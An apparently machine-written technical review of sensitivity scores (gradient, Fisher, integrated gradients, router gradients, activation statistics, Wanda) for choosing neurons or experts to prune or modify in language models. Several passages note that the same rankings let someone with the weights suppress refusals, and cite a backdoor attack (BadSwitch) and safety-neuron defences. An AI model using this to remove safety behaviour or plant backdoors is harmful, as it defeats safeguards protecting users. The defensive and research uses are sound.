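# Gradient-based and activation-based scores for choosing which neurons or experts to modify in a neural network

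## What is a sensitivity score, and what is it used for?

A sensitivity score estimates how much a neural network's behaviour would change if someone modified one part of it. Researchers compute the score for every part, rank the parts, and delete, alter or protect those at one end of the ranking. They do this to make a model smaller, to remove one skill or fact from it, or to attack or defend its safety training.

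Researchers can measure the effect of one part of a network directly by switching it off, running the network again, and seeing how the output changes. This is called ablation, but a network can have too many parts to test one by one. Pythia-160M, a very small language model by current standards, has 36,864 neurons of the kind that *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) examines, so testing each on a thousand prompts would take almost 37 million runs. The largest models may have billions of parts, according to *AtP* (2024), a paper on fast estimates. Researchers therefore use a score to estimate each part's effect first, then test only the parts near the end of the ranking that interests them.

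### The parts of a network

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for every possible next token. They do this with a stack of layers, each of which receives a list of numbers for every token, computes a result from it and adds the result to those numbers. Each layer's computation depends on its weights, which are numbers that were adjusted during training and stay fixed while the model is in use.

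Neurons are in each layer's feed-forward block. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing parts of language models, defines a neuron by two sets of weights. The incoming weights combine the block's input into a single number, the neuron's activation, which differs from token to token. The outgoing weights, multiplied by that activation, give what the neuron adds to the block's output. In image networks, people often instead score a channel, which is a filter that slides over the whole image.

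A forward pass runs an input through all the layers. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the result is. For language models, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. A gradient is the list of rates at which the loss would change if each weight, or each activation, changed slightly. If the rate for some weight is 3, raising that weight by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.003. A backward pass computes all these rates together, working from the loss back to the first layer, and takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. Training uses the gradient to adjust the weights, while scoring uses it without changing the model.

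Many recent language models are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. An MoE layer contains many separate feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small set of weights, called the router, that selects a few experts for each token. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes how the layer computes its output. The router computes a number, called a logit, for every expert. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest logits (top-k selection) and converts those logits into gate weights that add up to one. It then multiplies each selected expert's output by its gate weight and adds the results.

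If a layer has four experts, A to D, with logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for some token, and k is 2, then A and B run, with gate weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, and C and D do not. Real layers have many more experts. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, one of the models that Tseng and colleagues pruned, has 256 experts in each of 48 layers, 12,288 in all, and selects eight per layer for each token. The experts hold 116 billion of the model's 122 billion parameters, and all of them occupy memory, including those not selected for a given token.

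The general word for anything one can score and modify, from a single weight to a whole expert, is component.

### What an estimate saves

Exact measurement takes a separate run for each component on each prompt. A gradient-based score, which is computed from derivatives, covers all components in the same few passes. The method in *AtP* uses two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, so scoring Pythia's neurons on a thousand pairs would take three thousand passes, compared with the 37 million runs above. An activation-based score, which is computed from the components' outputs or from how often the router selects them, takes even less compute because it needs no backward pass.

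Gradient estimates save computation but can be far from the true effects. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) therefore run a few exact tests to learn how the estimates err, then correct the estimates for the components they did not test.

Experts number in the thousands rather than the millions, but testing each one exactly still takes more computation than one ordinary pass over the data. *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, which requires hiding the expert from the router, selecting again for every token, and recomputing the gate weights. Testing every expert this way covers only the removal of one expert at a time. NAEE, a method used as a comparison in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026), tries every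 possible subset of experts in a layer. There are 70 ways to keep four of eight experts, and about 6 × 10⁷⁵ ways to keep half of 256. Scoring components individually avoids this search, and most scores in use ignore how components work together.

### The common procedure

Tseng and colleagues describe a common recipe for pruning experts. With small changes it fits editing, attacks and defences too.

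1. Choose the calibration data, the examples on which to compute the score. A score registers only what the data bring out. If no example contains French, components that handle French stay idle and look dispensable. The set need not be large: in *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026), 32 samples already gave stable results for expert pruning, and 64 or 128 brought no consistent benefit.
2. Compute a score for each component on each example, then combine the examples, usually by averaging. It matters whether one averages signed or absolute values, because a component that raises the loss on half the examples and lowers it equally on the rest has a signed average of zero.
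3. Rank the components, either within each layer or across the whole model. Ranking within layers lets one take the same fraction from each. A ranking across the model may strip one layer and spare another.
4. Set the budget, which is how much one may modify. It can be a number of components, a number of parameters or a share of the tokens processed. Ten busy experts and ten idle ones are equal by count and very unequal by tokens, so Siddiky, Zhu and Dong (2026), in *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*, compare scores under both kinds of budget.
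5. Modify the selected components.
6. Measure the target effect, meaning the change one wanted, and the preserved performance, meaning how well the model still does everything else. Both measurements should use examples that played no part in the scoring.

The last step needs a control. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* compares switching off 2,672 neurons that were matched to counterparts in another model with switching off 2,672 others, spread over the layers in the same proportions, and repeats the control draw five times. Without this comparison, a reader could not tell whether the selection was good or whether switching off any 2,672 neurons would break the model.

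Checking that a modified model still performs well needs equal care, because damage can look like a successful edit. For example, a model that produces gibberish has also stopped refusing harmful requests. Siddiky and colleagues therefore sort answers by hand into refusals, substantive replies and degraded text.

### Ways of modifying a component

The simplest modification is zeroing, which sets the component's output to zero on every forward pass. If a neuron's activation is always close to 5, later layers have adapted to that steady contribution, and zeroing removes it along with any information carried by the small variations. Replacing the activation with its average removes only the variations. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) used averaging to look for neurons that matter mainly when the next token is rare.

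Dampening, a milder change, multiplies the component's output by a factor between zero and one. A factor above one amplifies the output. For experts, one can instead scale the router's logits, as *What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does with factors such as 0.8 and 1.2.

Another option is to fine-tune the selected components, training them further while all other weights stay frozen. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes this as a trade-off between two losses, one that rewards the desired change on target data and one that penalises drift from the original model on other data. Fine-tuning makes a lasting change to the weights, whereas zeroing and dampening can be temporary.

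In MoE models, it is also possible to stop the router from selecting an expert. Siddiky and colleagues do this by adding a negative number to the expert's logit before top-k selection. Blocking an expert this way differs from zeroing it. In the four-expert layer above, zeroing expert A reduces the layer's output to 0.27 times B's output. If A is blocked instead, the router selects B and C, and the output becomes 0.73 times B's output plus 0.27 times C's. The harm from blocking therefore depends on the substitute as well as on the blocked expert. If C computes nearly the same thing as A, blocking A may be quite safe even when A's contribution is large.

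A score that suits one modification can mislead about another. A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but zeroing a neuron is often a large change. Zeroing a neuron that is silent throughout the calibration data is harmless, yet forcing its activation to a high value might change the output a lot. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found a similar mismatch for facts stored in language models. Comparing results fact by fact, it found that causal tracing was unrelated to how well editing the weights at a given place worked. Causal tracing locates a fact by corrupting the input, then restoring activations one place at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer.

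### What people want from the ranking

Pruning removes the lowest-ranked components to make a model smaller without changing anything else about it. Tseng and colleagues estimate that removing half the experts of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B would free about 115 gigabytes of memory. The serious mistake is to rank a component near the bottom when the model needs it. Which components are needed depends on the purpose, and Liu and colleagues recommend different scores for keeping a model's general ability and for keeping one chosen skill.

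Editing and attacks aim to change one specific behavior by modifying the highest-scoring neurons or experts. In an example from the survey by Zhang and colleagues, researchers zeroed neurons that were active mainly for Chinese, and the model answered in English instead. Someone who has a model's weights can try the same approach to suppress its refusals.

A score for overall importance is a poor guide for choosing which components to modify when removing an unwanted behaviour, because the highest-scoring components may be ones the whole model depends on. Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* that removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B left the model repeating itself. That would eliminate the unwanted behaviour, but also the model's other abilities. Researchers therefore use contrastive scores, which compare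 a component's score on target data with its score on general data.

Defenders want much the same ranking as attackers. They may freeze the components that safety depends on, so that later fine-tuning cannot alter them, or train those components further, as in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026). Their task is harder in one respect, because they have to consider every set of components whose modification breaks the model's refusals, while an attacker needs only one.

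### Use and influence

A component's use is how often or how strongly it is active, and its influence is how much the output depends on it. A component that is constantly active can have little influence, while one that is rarely active can have a large influence on a few inputs.

Some components of a network are selected often or strongly active but have little effect on its output. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) observe in *The Expert Strikes Back* that an expert's output may be close to zero even when the router selects it. A strongly active neuron can also have no effect if a later layer cancels its contribution. Other components are rarely active but important. The three experts that Su and colleagues identified have their decisive effect on the first token of a text, which hardly changes a count of tokens processed. The calibration data also matter, because almost any method would give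 such a component a low score if the data lacked the inputs that activate it.

Hu and colleagues distinguish between domain experts and driver experts. The router selects a domain expert often and with high certainty for a particular kind of text. A driver expert has a large effect on the model's output distribution, so disturbing its routing shifts the model's predictions. The two groups overlap, so some experts are both heavily used and influential.

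*From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) tests whether observed usage statistics predict an expert's importance, which it measures by intervention as the rise in loss when the expert's output is set to zero at a single token. None of the four statistics reliably predicted this rise in any of the three models tested. Pruning is a broader intervention that removes many experts for all tokens at once, and the paper does not conclude that pruning by usage fails. In many layers of the model it examined most closely, almost any choice of expert to remove did little harm.

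As a first approximation, activation-based scores measure how much a neuron or expert is used, and gradient-based scores measure how much influence it has. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) makes this distinction, using activations to identify which experts the router selects and gradients to identify which ones the loss is sensitive to. But a gradient captures influence only for small changes, and some activation-based scores include more than use. For instance, the score in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* multiplies a neuron's activation by the size of its outgoing weights, so a highly active neuron with almost no connection to the next layer ranks low.

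## How do gradient-based scores work?

The simplest gradient-based scores assume that the loss keeps changing at the rate given by the gradient until a weight reaches zero. Others correct for changes in that rate, which takes more computation.

### From a small change to removal

Suppose a weight has the value w, and the loss L changes at rate g as the weight changes. Setting the weight to zero moves it by −w. If the rate held all the way, the loss would change by

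L(0) − L(w) ≈ −w·g

A weight of 2 with a gradient of −0.5 gives +1, so removing it should raise the loss by about 1. With a gradient of +0.5, removal should lower the loss by about 1. This first-order estimate uses the first derivative of the loss and ignores how that derivative changes as the weight goes to zero.

In *SNIP*, Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) use the size of this estimate, |w·g|, to prune a network before training it. They derive it by multiplying each weight by a switch c, which is 1 if the weight is present and 0 if it is removed. They then let c take values in between and compute how fast the loss changes as c starts to move away from 1. This rate equals w·g, as *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) shows. Lee and colleagues ignore the sign because training can use a connection that has a strong effect in either direction.

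The plain gradient size |g| measures how much the loss changes when each weight moves by the same small amount, whereas |w·g| estimates the change from removing the weight. For example, one weight might be 0.01 with a gradient of 5, and another 2 with a gradient of 0.5. Raising each by 0.001 changes the loss by 0.005 and 0.0005 respectively, so |g| ranks the smaller weight first. Removing them changes the loss by about 0.05 and 1, so |w·g| ranks the larger weight first.

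The plain gradient also depends on how the network's weights are scaled. In many networks, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves every output unchanged. This rescaling divides the gradients of the incoming weights by ten but doesn't change w·g. Still, |g| is a reasonable choice if the planned modification shifts every weight by a similar small amount, as in the first steps of some kinds of fine-tuning.

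The same reasoning applies to a neuron or a channel, with its activation a in place of the weight. The score is then |a·∂L/∂a|, where ∂L/∂a is the rate at which the loss changes with the activation. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) use this score for image networks in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. A channel has an activation at every position in the image, so they average the product a·∂L/∂a over positions and then take the absolute value.

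All these scores depend on which loss is differentiated. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) computes |w·g| from the probability that a language model gives to a response, given the prompt. Siddiky and colleagues use the probability of the prompt's tokens, without a response. The first loss is sensitive to the parts of the network that produce the response, and the second to the parts that predict the prompt's wording.

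### The second-order estimate

The first-order estimate fails badly at the bottom of a valley. Suppose the loss depends on one weight as ½(w − 2)², and training has brought the weight to 2. The gradient there is zero, so the estimate is that removal costs nothing. In fact the loss at w = 0 is 2. The missing information is the curvature h, which is the rate at which the gradient itself changes. Including it gives

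L(0) − L(w) ≈ −w·g + ½·h·w²

In the example, h is 1, so the estimate is ½ × 1 × 2² = 2, which is exact because this loss is a parabola.

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, built a pruning method on the curvature term. With many weights, curvature becomes a table, called the Hessian, with an entry for every pair of weights. Their network had about 2,600 adjustable weights and so about 6.5 million entries. They made the problem manageable with three assumptions:

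- Removing several weights costs the sum of what removing each one costs, so that only the Hessian's diagonal matters (one entry per weight).
- Training has converged, so the first-order term is zero.
- The loss is close to a parabola, so that higher-order terms are negligible.

This leaves the score ½·h·w². They computed the diagonal with a procedure much like an ordinary backward pass, deleted the weights with the lowest scores, retrained the network and repeated.

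The network read handwritten digits from zip codes. Deleting weights by this score raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first. The sum of the scores also predicted the rise in error well until about 800 weights, or 30%, were gone. Beyond that, the prediction fell short, partly because interactions between the deleted weights became important. With retraining, performance stayed almost the same until about 60% of the weights were gone.

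Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, used the whole Hessian, which keeps the interactions between weights. They found that pruning by weight size or by Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights. But a full Hessian for a model with seven billion weights would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so methods at that scale have to approximate it.

Even the Hessian's diagonal can be slow to compute. Molchanov and colleagues took 30 times as long to compute Optimal Brain Damage scores as their first-order scores, although they note that a better implementation might take only 50% longer. *Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a survey, describes first-order methods as much faster, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy.

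The curvature term is necessary when the first-order term is close to zero for reasons unrelated to the component's importance. This normally happens in a trained network when one averages signed gradients, but other averages avoid the problem.

### Four ways to average

To see how the choice of average affects a ranking, take two weights, both equal to 1 so that w·g and g are the same, and four examples:

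| | Gradients | Mean | Mean absolute value | Mean square | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating weight | +0.4, −0.4, +0.4, −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Steady weight | +0.1, +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |

The signed mean ranks the steady weight first. The other three statistics rank the alternating weight first. The last two columns are linked by an identity that holds for any set of numbers:

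mean square = (mean)² + variance

For the alternating weight, 0.16 = 0 + 0.16. For the steady weight, 0.01 = 0.01 + 0.

The right ranking depends on what one wants to preserve. By the first-order estimate, removing the alternating weight leaves the average loss unchanged but changes the loss on every example by 0.4. The weight can therefore be removed if only the average matters, but should be kept if the model needs to behave as before on each example. Molchanov and colleagues found that pruning by the absolute change gave better accuracy than pruning by the signed change.

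When one takes the absolute value matters as much as whether one takes it. *SNIP* takes it after averaging the loss over a batch of examples, so positive and negative gradients cancel and the alternating weight would score zero. Wei and colleagues take the absolute value for each example and then average, so the same weight scores 0.4. Both versions are called the SNIP score. The difference mattered less in *SNIP* because it scored untrained networks, where training had not yet driven the average gradient towards zero. The score used by Siddiky and colleagues falls between the two, because gradients from different tokens of one prompt can cancel but gradients from different prompts cannot.

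Mean squares and mean absolute values can also rank components differently. If a component has a gradient of 1 on one example in a hundred and 0 on the rest, its mean absolute value and mean square are both 0.01. A component with a gradient of 0.05 on every example has a mean absolute value of 0.05 and a mean square of 0.0025. Squaring therefore favours components that matter a lot on a few inputs.

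### Why mostly variance is left after training

Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the average loss and settles where no small change lowers it further. At that point, the mean gradient over the training data is close to zero, but the gradients on individual examples are not, because slightly increasing a weight would still lower the loss on some texts and raise it on others, by amounts that balance. By the identity above, the mean squared gradient is then almost entirely variance.

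The same holds for neurons, because a neuron's a·∂L/∂a equals the sum of w·g over its outgoing weights. If the average w·g is zero for each of those weights, the neuron's average a·∂L/∂a is also zero.

Molchanov and colleagues use this to explain why their score works in a trained network. If w·g, or its counterpart for activations, follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ, then its mean absolute value is σ·√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. The score therefore measures how widely the component's effects spread across examples. By their formula, it is proportional to the standard deviation, not to the variance as they state. The ranking of single components is the same either way.

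The cancellation is only approximate, since training usually stops before the mean gradient reaches zero. It also applies only to the data and loss used in training. On harmful requests, or on a skill the model has not learned, the mean gradient may be far from zero. Its sign then gives the direction in which fine-tuning on those examples would first move the weight.

### Fisher information

The mean square gradient is also a rough stand-in for curvature. Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018), in *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning*, start from the second-order formula, drop the first-order term and replace h by the mean square gradient. Their score is

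½ · w² · mean(g²)

This is half the mean square of w·g, so it requires only first derivatives. They found that restoring the first-order term made pruning worse. Without corrections for the amount of computation, their score performed similarly to that of Molchanov and colleagues. This is unsurprising, since both scores average much the same numbers, squared in their score and as absolute values in Molchanov's.

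The name comes from Fisher information, a statistical measure of how strongly a model's predicted probabilities depend on its weights. To compute its diagonal, one samples outputs from the model's own predictions on many inputs and averages the squared gradients of their log probabilities. The empirical Fisher information uses the answers recorded in the data instead of sampled outputs, so its diagonal is the mean squared gradient of the usual loss. Selective Synaptic Dampening, a method for making a model forget chosen data, uses this diagonal to choose which weights to modify.

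Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, argue that people trust the empirical Fisher information too readily. The true Fisher information is a well-founded approximation to curvature. The empirical Fisher matches it only if the model can reproduce the real distribution of answers and has had enough data for its size to do so. In their simplest counterexample, fitting a line to points, the empirical Fisher scales each example's contribution by its squared error. A model that fits the points perfectly therefore gets a value of zero, even though changing its weights would quickly increase the loss.

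Scores based on the empirical Fisher information therefore give the most weight to the examples a model predicts worst. If a language model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.99, the gradient on that token's logit (the number from which the model computes the probability) has a size of only 0.01, compared with 0.5 when the probability is 0.5. Components that support well-learned answers may therefore get low scores. One remedy is to draw one output per example from the model's predictions. Kunstner and colleagues point out that this gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher information with the same amount of computation as the empirical version. They still consider the empirical version useful for describing how noisy gradients are, and suggest that this may explain its practical success.

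### Integrated gradients

A component can be essential and still have a gradient of zero on every example. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4, and the loss falls by 1 as the activation rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat from 1 to 4. The neuron is saturated, meaning that small changes in its activation no longer affect the loss. At 4, the gradient, the curvature and every score described so far are zero, even though switching the neuron off would raise the loss by 1.

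Integrated gradients avoid this by measuring the gradient along the whole path and not only at its end. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced the method to find out which parts of an input a prediction depends on. It moves the input in a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to its real value, and adds up the gradients on the way. Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025), in *SIMU*, apply it to neurons in language models. They scale a neuron's activation from zero to its real value a in m equal steps and compute

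score = a × (average of ∂L/∂a at a/m, 2a/m, …, a)

In the example above, the gradient is −1 for a quarter of the path and 0 for the rest. The average is −0.25, and multiplying it by 4 gives −1, the neuron's full effect on the loss. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes this as capturing the regions where the output changes substantially, which a gradient at the end point misses.

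A helpful neuron lowers the loss, so its score by this formula is negative. Agarwal and colleagues select the neurons whose scores are close to the highest in the layer. With the formula as printed, that rule would select neurons that work against the answer, so finding those that support it requires reversing the sign.

The result in the example is exact because adding up a rate of change along a path gives the total change. The scores of everything that changes along the path therefore add up to the difference in loss between its two ends. This property is called completeness, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that it also holds for curved paths. Because of completeness, however, the method is not a useful shortcut for a single neuron. With enough steps, it reproduces the effect of zeroing that neuron, which one extra forward pass could measure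 directly.

The method saves computation only if it varies many neurons together, such as all the neurons in a layer, so that one series of passes scores them all. Their scores then add up to the effect of zeroing the whole layer. An individual score may differ from the effect of zeroing that neuron alone, because the gradients along the path are computed with all the other neurons in the layer also partly switched off.

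The compute required depends mainly on the number of steps. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that, in the original work on integrated gradients, 20 to 300 steps brought the sum within 5% of the exact value.

### The gradient of a router

In an MoE model, one can score an expert by how strongly the loss responds to its router logit. Siddiky and colleagues rank experts this way, and BadSwitch, a backdoor attack on MoE models, also uses a gradient score to choose experts. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the gradient for layers in which the selected experts' gate weights sum to one.

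Let zₑ be the logit of expert e, pₑ its gate weight, Eₑ its output, and o the layer's output, a mixture of the selected experts' outputs.

1. Raise zₑ by a tiny amount ε. The gate weight pₑ grows by ε·pₑ·(1 − pₑ). Since the weights must still add up to one, the weight of every other selected expert f shrinks by ε·pₑ·p_f.
2. The layer's output therefore moves by ε·pₑ·(Eₑ − o), towards expert e's output and away from the current mixture.
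3. Let d be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The loss changes by the dot product of d with that movement, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results.

The derivative for expert e is therefore

∂L/∂zₑ = pₑ · d·(Eₑ − o)

The derivative is zero for any expert the router did not select, because that expert's logit is not used in the calculation unless the selection changes.

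The formula combines use and influence, so the two can't be cleanly contrasted. Use is measured by whether the router selects an expert and by the expert's gate weight. A token adds nothing to the expert's score if the router doesn't select the expert for it, and otherwise adds an amount proportional to the gate weight. Influence enters through d, while Eₑ − o measures how distinctive the expert is. An expert whose output equals the mixture output o scores zero however often the router selects it. So when a router-gradient score and a count of selections rank experts differently, the cause must be d, Eₑ − o, or the way the scores are summed over tokens.

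In the four-expert layer from the previous section, the router selects A and B with gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Suppose d has a dot product of −2 with A's output, so that A lowers the loss, and +1 with B's output. Its dot product with the mixture is then 0.73 × (−2) + 0.27 × 1 = −1.19. The derivative for A is 0.73 × (−2 + 1.19), or about −0.59, and the derivative for B is 0.27 × (1 + 1.19), or about +0.59.

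The two derivatives are equal in size because raising all the selected logits by the same amount changes no gate weight, which means the derivatives must add up to zero. In a model that selects two experts per token, such as Mixtral-8x7B, the absolute derivative is therefore the same for both experts on any single token, and their scores can differ only when tokens are combined. If a layer selected only one expert and gave it a weight of one, the derivative would always be zero.

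The router derivative also doesn't directly estimate the effect of removing an expert. The derivatives for A and B have the same size, but by the first-order estimate, zeroing A's output would raise the loss by 0.73 × 2 = 1.46, while zeroing B's would lower it by 0.27. If A were removed and B took over the whole gate weight, the loss would rise by about 1 + 1.19 = 2.19. In general, that change is the negative of the removed expert's router derivative, divided by one minus its gate weight. If the router instead replaces A with C, the change depends on C's output, which the forward pass never computed. This is one reason gradient predictions can fail when experts switch.

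Some models compute the gate weights over all the experts and don't renormalise them over the selected ones, so the selected experts' weights add up to less than one (Nahshan, Daniel and colleagues, 2026, *Cross-Entropy Guided Routing in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*). Raising the logit of an unselected expert then takes weight away from the selected ones. The derivative for that logit becomes −pₑ·d·o, which is not zero but contains no information about the unselected expert's own output. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes how researchers sometimes change the backward pass during training so that all the experts receive a gradient, but finding out what an idle expert would contribute still requires running it.

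Siddiky and colleagues take the gradient with respect to the router's weights rather than its logits. Each expert has one row of router weights, and its logit is the dot product of that row with the token's vector. The row's gradient is therefore that vector multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit, as *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) shows. For one token, the average absolute gradient over the row is the absolute value of that derivative times the average absolute value of the vector's entries. For a whole prompt, the tokens' gradients are added together before the absolute value is taken, so a heavily used expert can get a low score if it raises the loss on some tokens and lowers it on others.

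### Time and memory

A first-order score takes about three times as long to compute as an activation-based score on the same data because it requires a backward pass. Siddiky and colleagues point out that this extra computation happens only once, when the experts are chosen, not each time the modified model runs.

Memory is often the tighter limit. A model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Storing a gradient for each weight takes another 14, and a running total of squared gradients at four bytes each takes 28 more. The backward pass also needs intermediate results from the forward pass, which must be stored or recomputed.

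Computing gradients for fewer weights reduces the storage needed. Each of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B has a router row of 2,048 weights, so scoring the experts by their router rows takes about 12.6 million gradients, compared with about 30 billion for the whole model. Skipping the other weights' gradients also reduces the backward pass's computation by up to about half. But the pass still has to run back through the layers to the earliest router, so it needs many of the intermediate results.

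The choice of average also affects how much computation the score takes. Software normally sums the weight gradients over a whole batch, which is enough for a signed mean but not for a mean absolute value or a mean square. Squaring the batch total doesn't help, because positive and negative gradients have already cancelled. The simplest solution is to run a separate backward pass for each example. Neurons and channels don't need this, because their activations and gradients stay separate for each example within a batch. As Theis and colleagues note, one can compute the score for them during an ordinary backward pass with little extra computation.

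## How do activation-based scores work?

Activation-based scores use each component's outputs, recorded as the calibration data runs through the network. They differ in how they reduce thousands of recorded values to one number per component.

### Five statistics for a neuron

*Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) removes skills from language models by zeroing neurons. It compares four statistics for ranking the neurons: frequency, mean absolute value, root mean square and standard deviation. The table adds the plain mean and applies all five to three neurons, each recorded on four tokens.

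| Activations | Frequency | Mean | Mean absolute value | Root mean square | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 8 | 25% | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 3, −3, 3, −3 | 50% | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Frequency is the share of tokens on which the activation is above zero. It ignores size, so an activation of 0.01 counts as much as one of 8. It makes most sense when the network turns every negative activation into zero, because each neuron is then either on or off. In the MoE experts that Herbst and colleagues study, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly negative, but frequency would count that neuron as off. Pochinkov and Schoots don't use frequency in attention blocks, the parts of a layer that pass information between tokens, because nothing there removes negative values.

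As with gradients, positive and negative values cancel in the mean, so the third neuron scores zero. The mean absolute value and the root mean square (the square root of the average squared activation) both measure distance from zero. The root mean square gives extra weight to large values, so the second neuron scores 4 by that measure and 2 by the mean absolute value. Both measures treat zero as the neuron's neutral state. Pochinkov and Schoots justify this by observing that most neurons' activations cluster sharply around zero.

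The standard deviation measures how far a neuron's activations typically are from their mean, so a neuron with the same activation on every token scores zero, however large that activation is. The standard deviation is used because such a neuron gives later layers no information about the input.

Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, combine all four statistics by adapting each to compare a neuron's response to images with text against its response to text alone, then adding the results. They count a neuron as active when the size of its activation exceeds a threshold, which solves the problem with negative values. Three of the four results lie between 0 and 1, but the one based on variance has no upper limit, so it may largely determine the ranking among neurons with large activations.

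### Zeroing a neuron or fixing it at its average

The first neuron in the table ranks above the second by mean but below it by variance (the square of the standard deviation). Both rankings can be right because they apply to different modifications.

Zeroing the first neuron changes its activation by 5 on every token, an average squared change of 25. Zeroing the second changes nothing on three tokens and changes the activation by 8 on the fourth, an average squared change of 16. This average is the square of the neuron's root mean square activation. *From Quantum Annealing to Alloy Discovery* (2025), a paper on alloy design that includes a pruning method, derives the same result for a whole layer, where the average squared changes from the zeroed neurons add up. By this measure, the second neuron is safer to zero. The next layer relies on the first neuron's constant 5, even though that constant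 carries no information.

Now suppose one fixes each neuron at its average instead. The first neuron stays at 5, so nothing changes. The second becomes 2, 2, 2, 2 in place of 0, 0, 0, 8. The squared changes are 4, 4, 4 and 36, which average 12, the neuron's variance. The same identity as for gradients links the two costs:

(root mean square)² = (mean)² + variance

A neuron's mean squared activation equals its squared mean plus its variance, which gives 25 = 25 + 0 for the first neuron and 16 = 4 + 12 for the second. Fixing a neuron at its average instead of at zero reduces the mean squared change in its activation by the squared mean.

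Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025) show in *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* that one can fix a neuron at its average and still delete it. A neuron fixed at 5 with an outgoing weight of 0.3 always adds 1.5 to the corresponding output. One can add that 1.5 to the output's bias, a constant the layer adds anyway, and then remove the neuron with all its weights. When they removed the half of an image model's feed-forward neurons with the lowest variance, accuracy before retraining was 66.4% with this correction and 26.0% without it. The ranking was the same both times, so the difference came entirely from the correction.

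They also show that it matters where one records the activation. A neuron's weighted input may have a large variance, swinging between −10 and −4, but the activation function turns all those values into numbers close to zero. Ranking neurons by their variance before the activation function left the same model with an accuracy of 0.4%.

Fixing a neuron at its average activation is safe only on data that resemble the calibration data. If a neuron's activation is always 5 on English text and 0 on French text, and the calibration data contain only English, its measured variance is zero. Fixing it at 5 would then give it the wrong activation on every French sentence.

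All these statistics also leave out the neuron's outgoing weights, so they measure the change in the neuron, not in the layer's output. Multiplying the root mean square by the norm of the outgoing weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) corrects this. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) does so for neurons inside experts. It multiplies each activation by the expert's gate weight, takes the square root of the summed squares, and multiplies the result by the norm of the neuron's outgoing weights. This score is proportional to the typical size of the change in the layer's output when only that neuron is zeroed.

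When several neurons are zeroed together, their effects on the next layer interact. If two neurons have identical activations and identical outgoing weights, zeroing both changes the output by twice as much as zeroing one, so the squared change is four times as large. If their activations are identical but their outgoing weights are opposite, zeroing both leaves the output unchanged. The derivation in *From Quantum Annealing to Alloy Discovery* therefore includes a term for every pair of neurons when it considers the next layer, and a score for single neurons omits those terms.

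### Wanda: a score for single weights

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to single weights. Their score, Wanda, is

score = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects input j to output i, and ‖Xⱼ‖ is the norm of input j over all the calibration tokens. The formula follows from what removing the weight does:

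1. Output i is a sum of terms, one for each input. The term for input j is Wᵢⱼ·xⱼ.
2. Setting the weight to zero removes that term, so on each token the output changes by −Wᵢⱼ·xⱼ.
3. Squaring these changes and adding them up over the tokens gives Wᵢⱼ²·‖Xⱼ‖², which is the square of the score.

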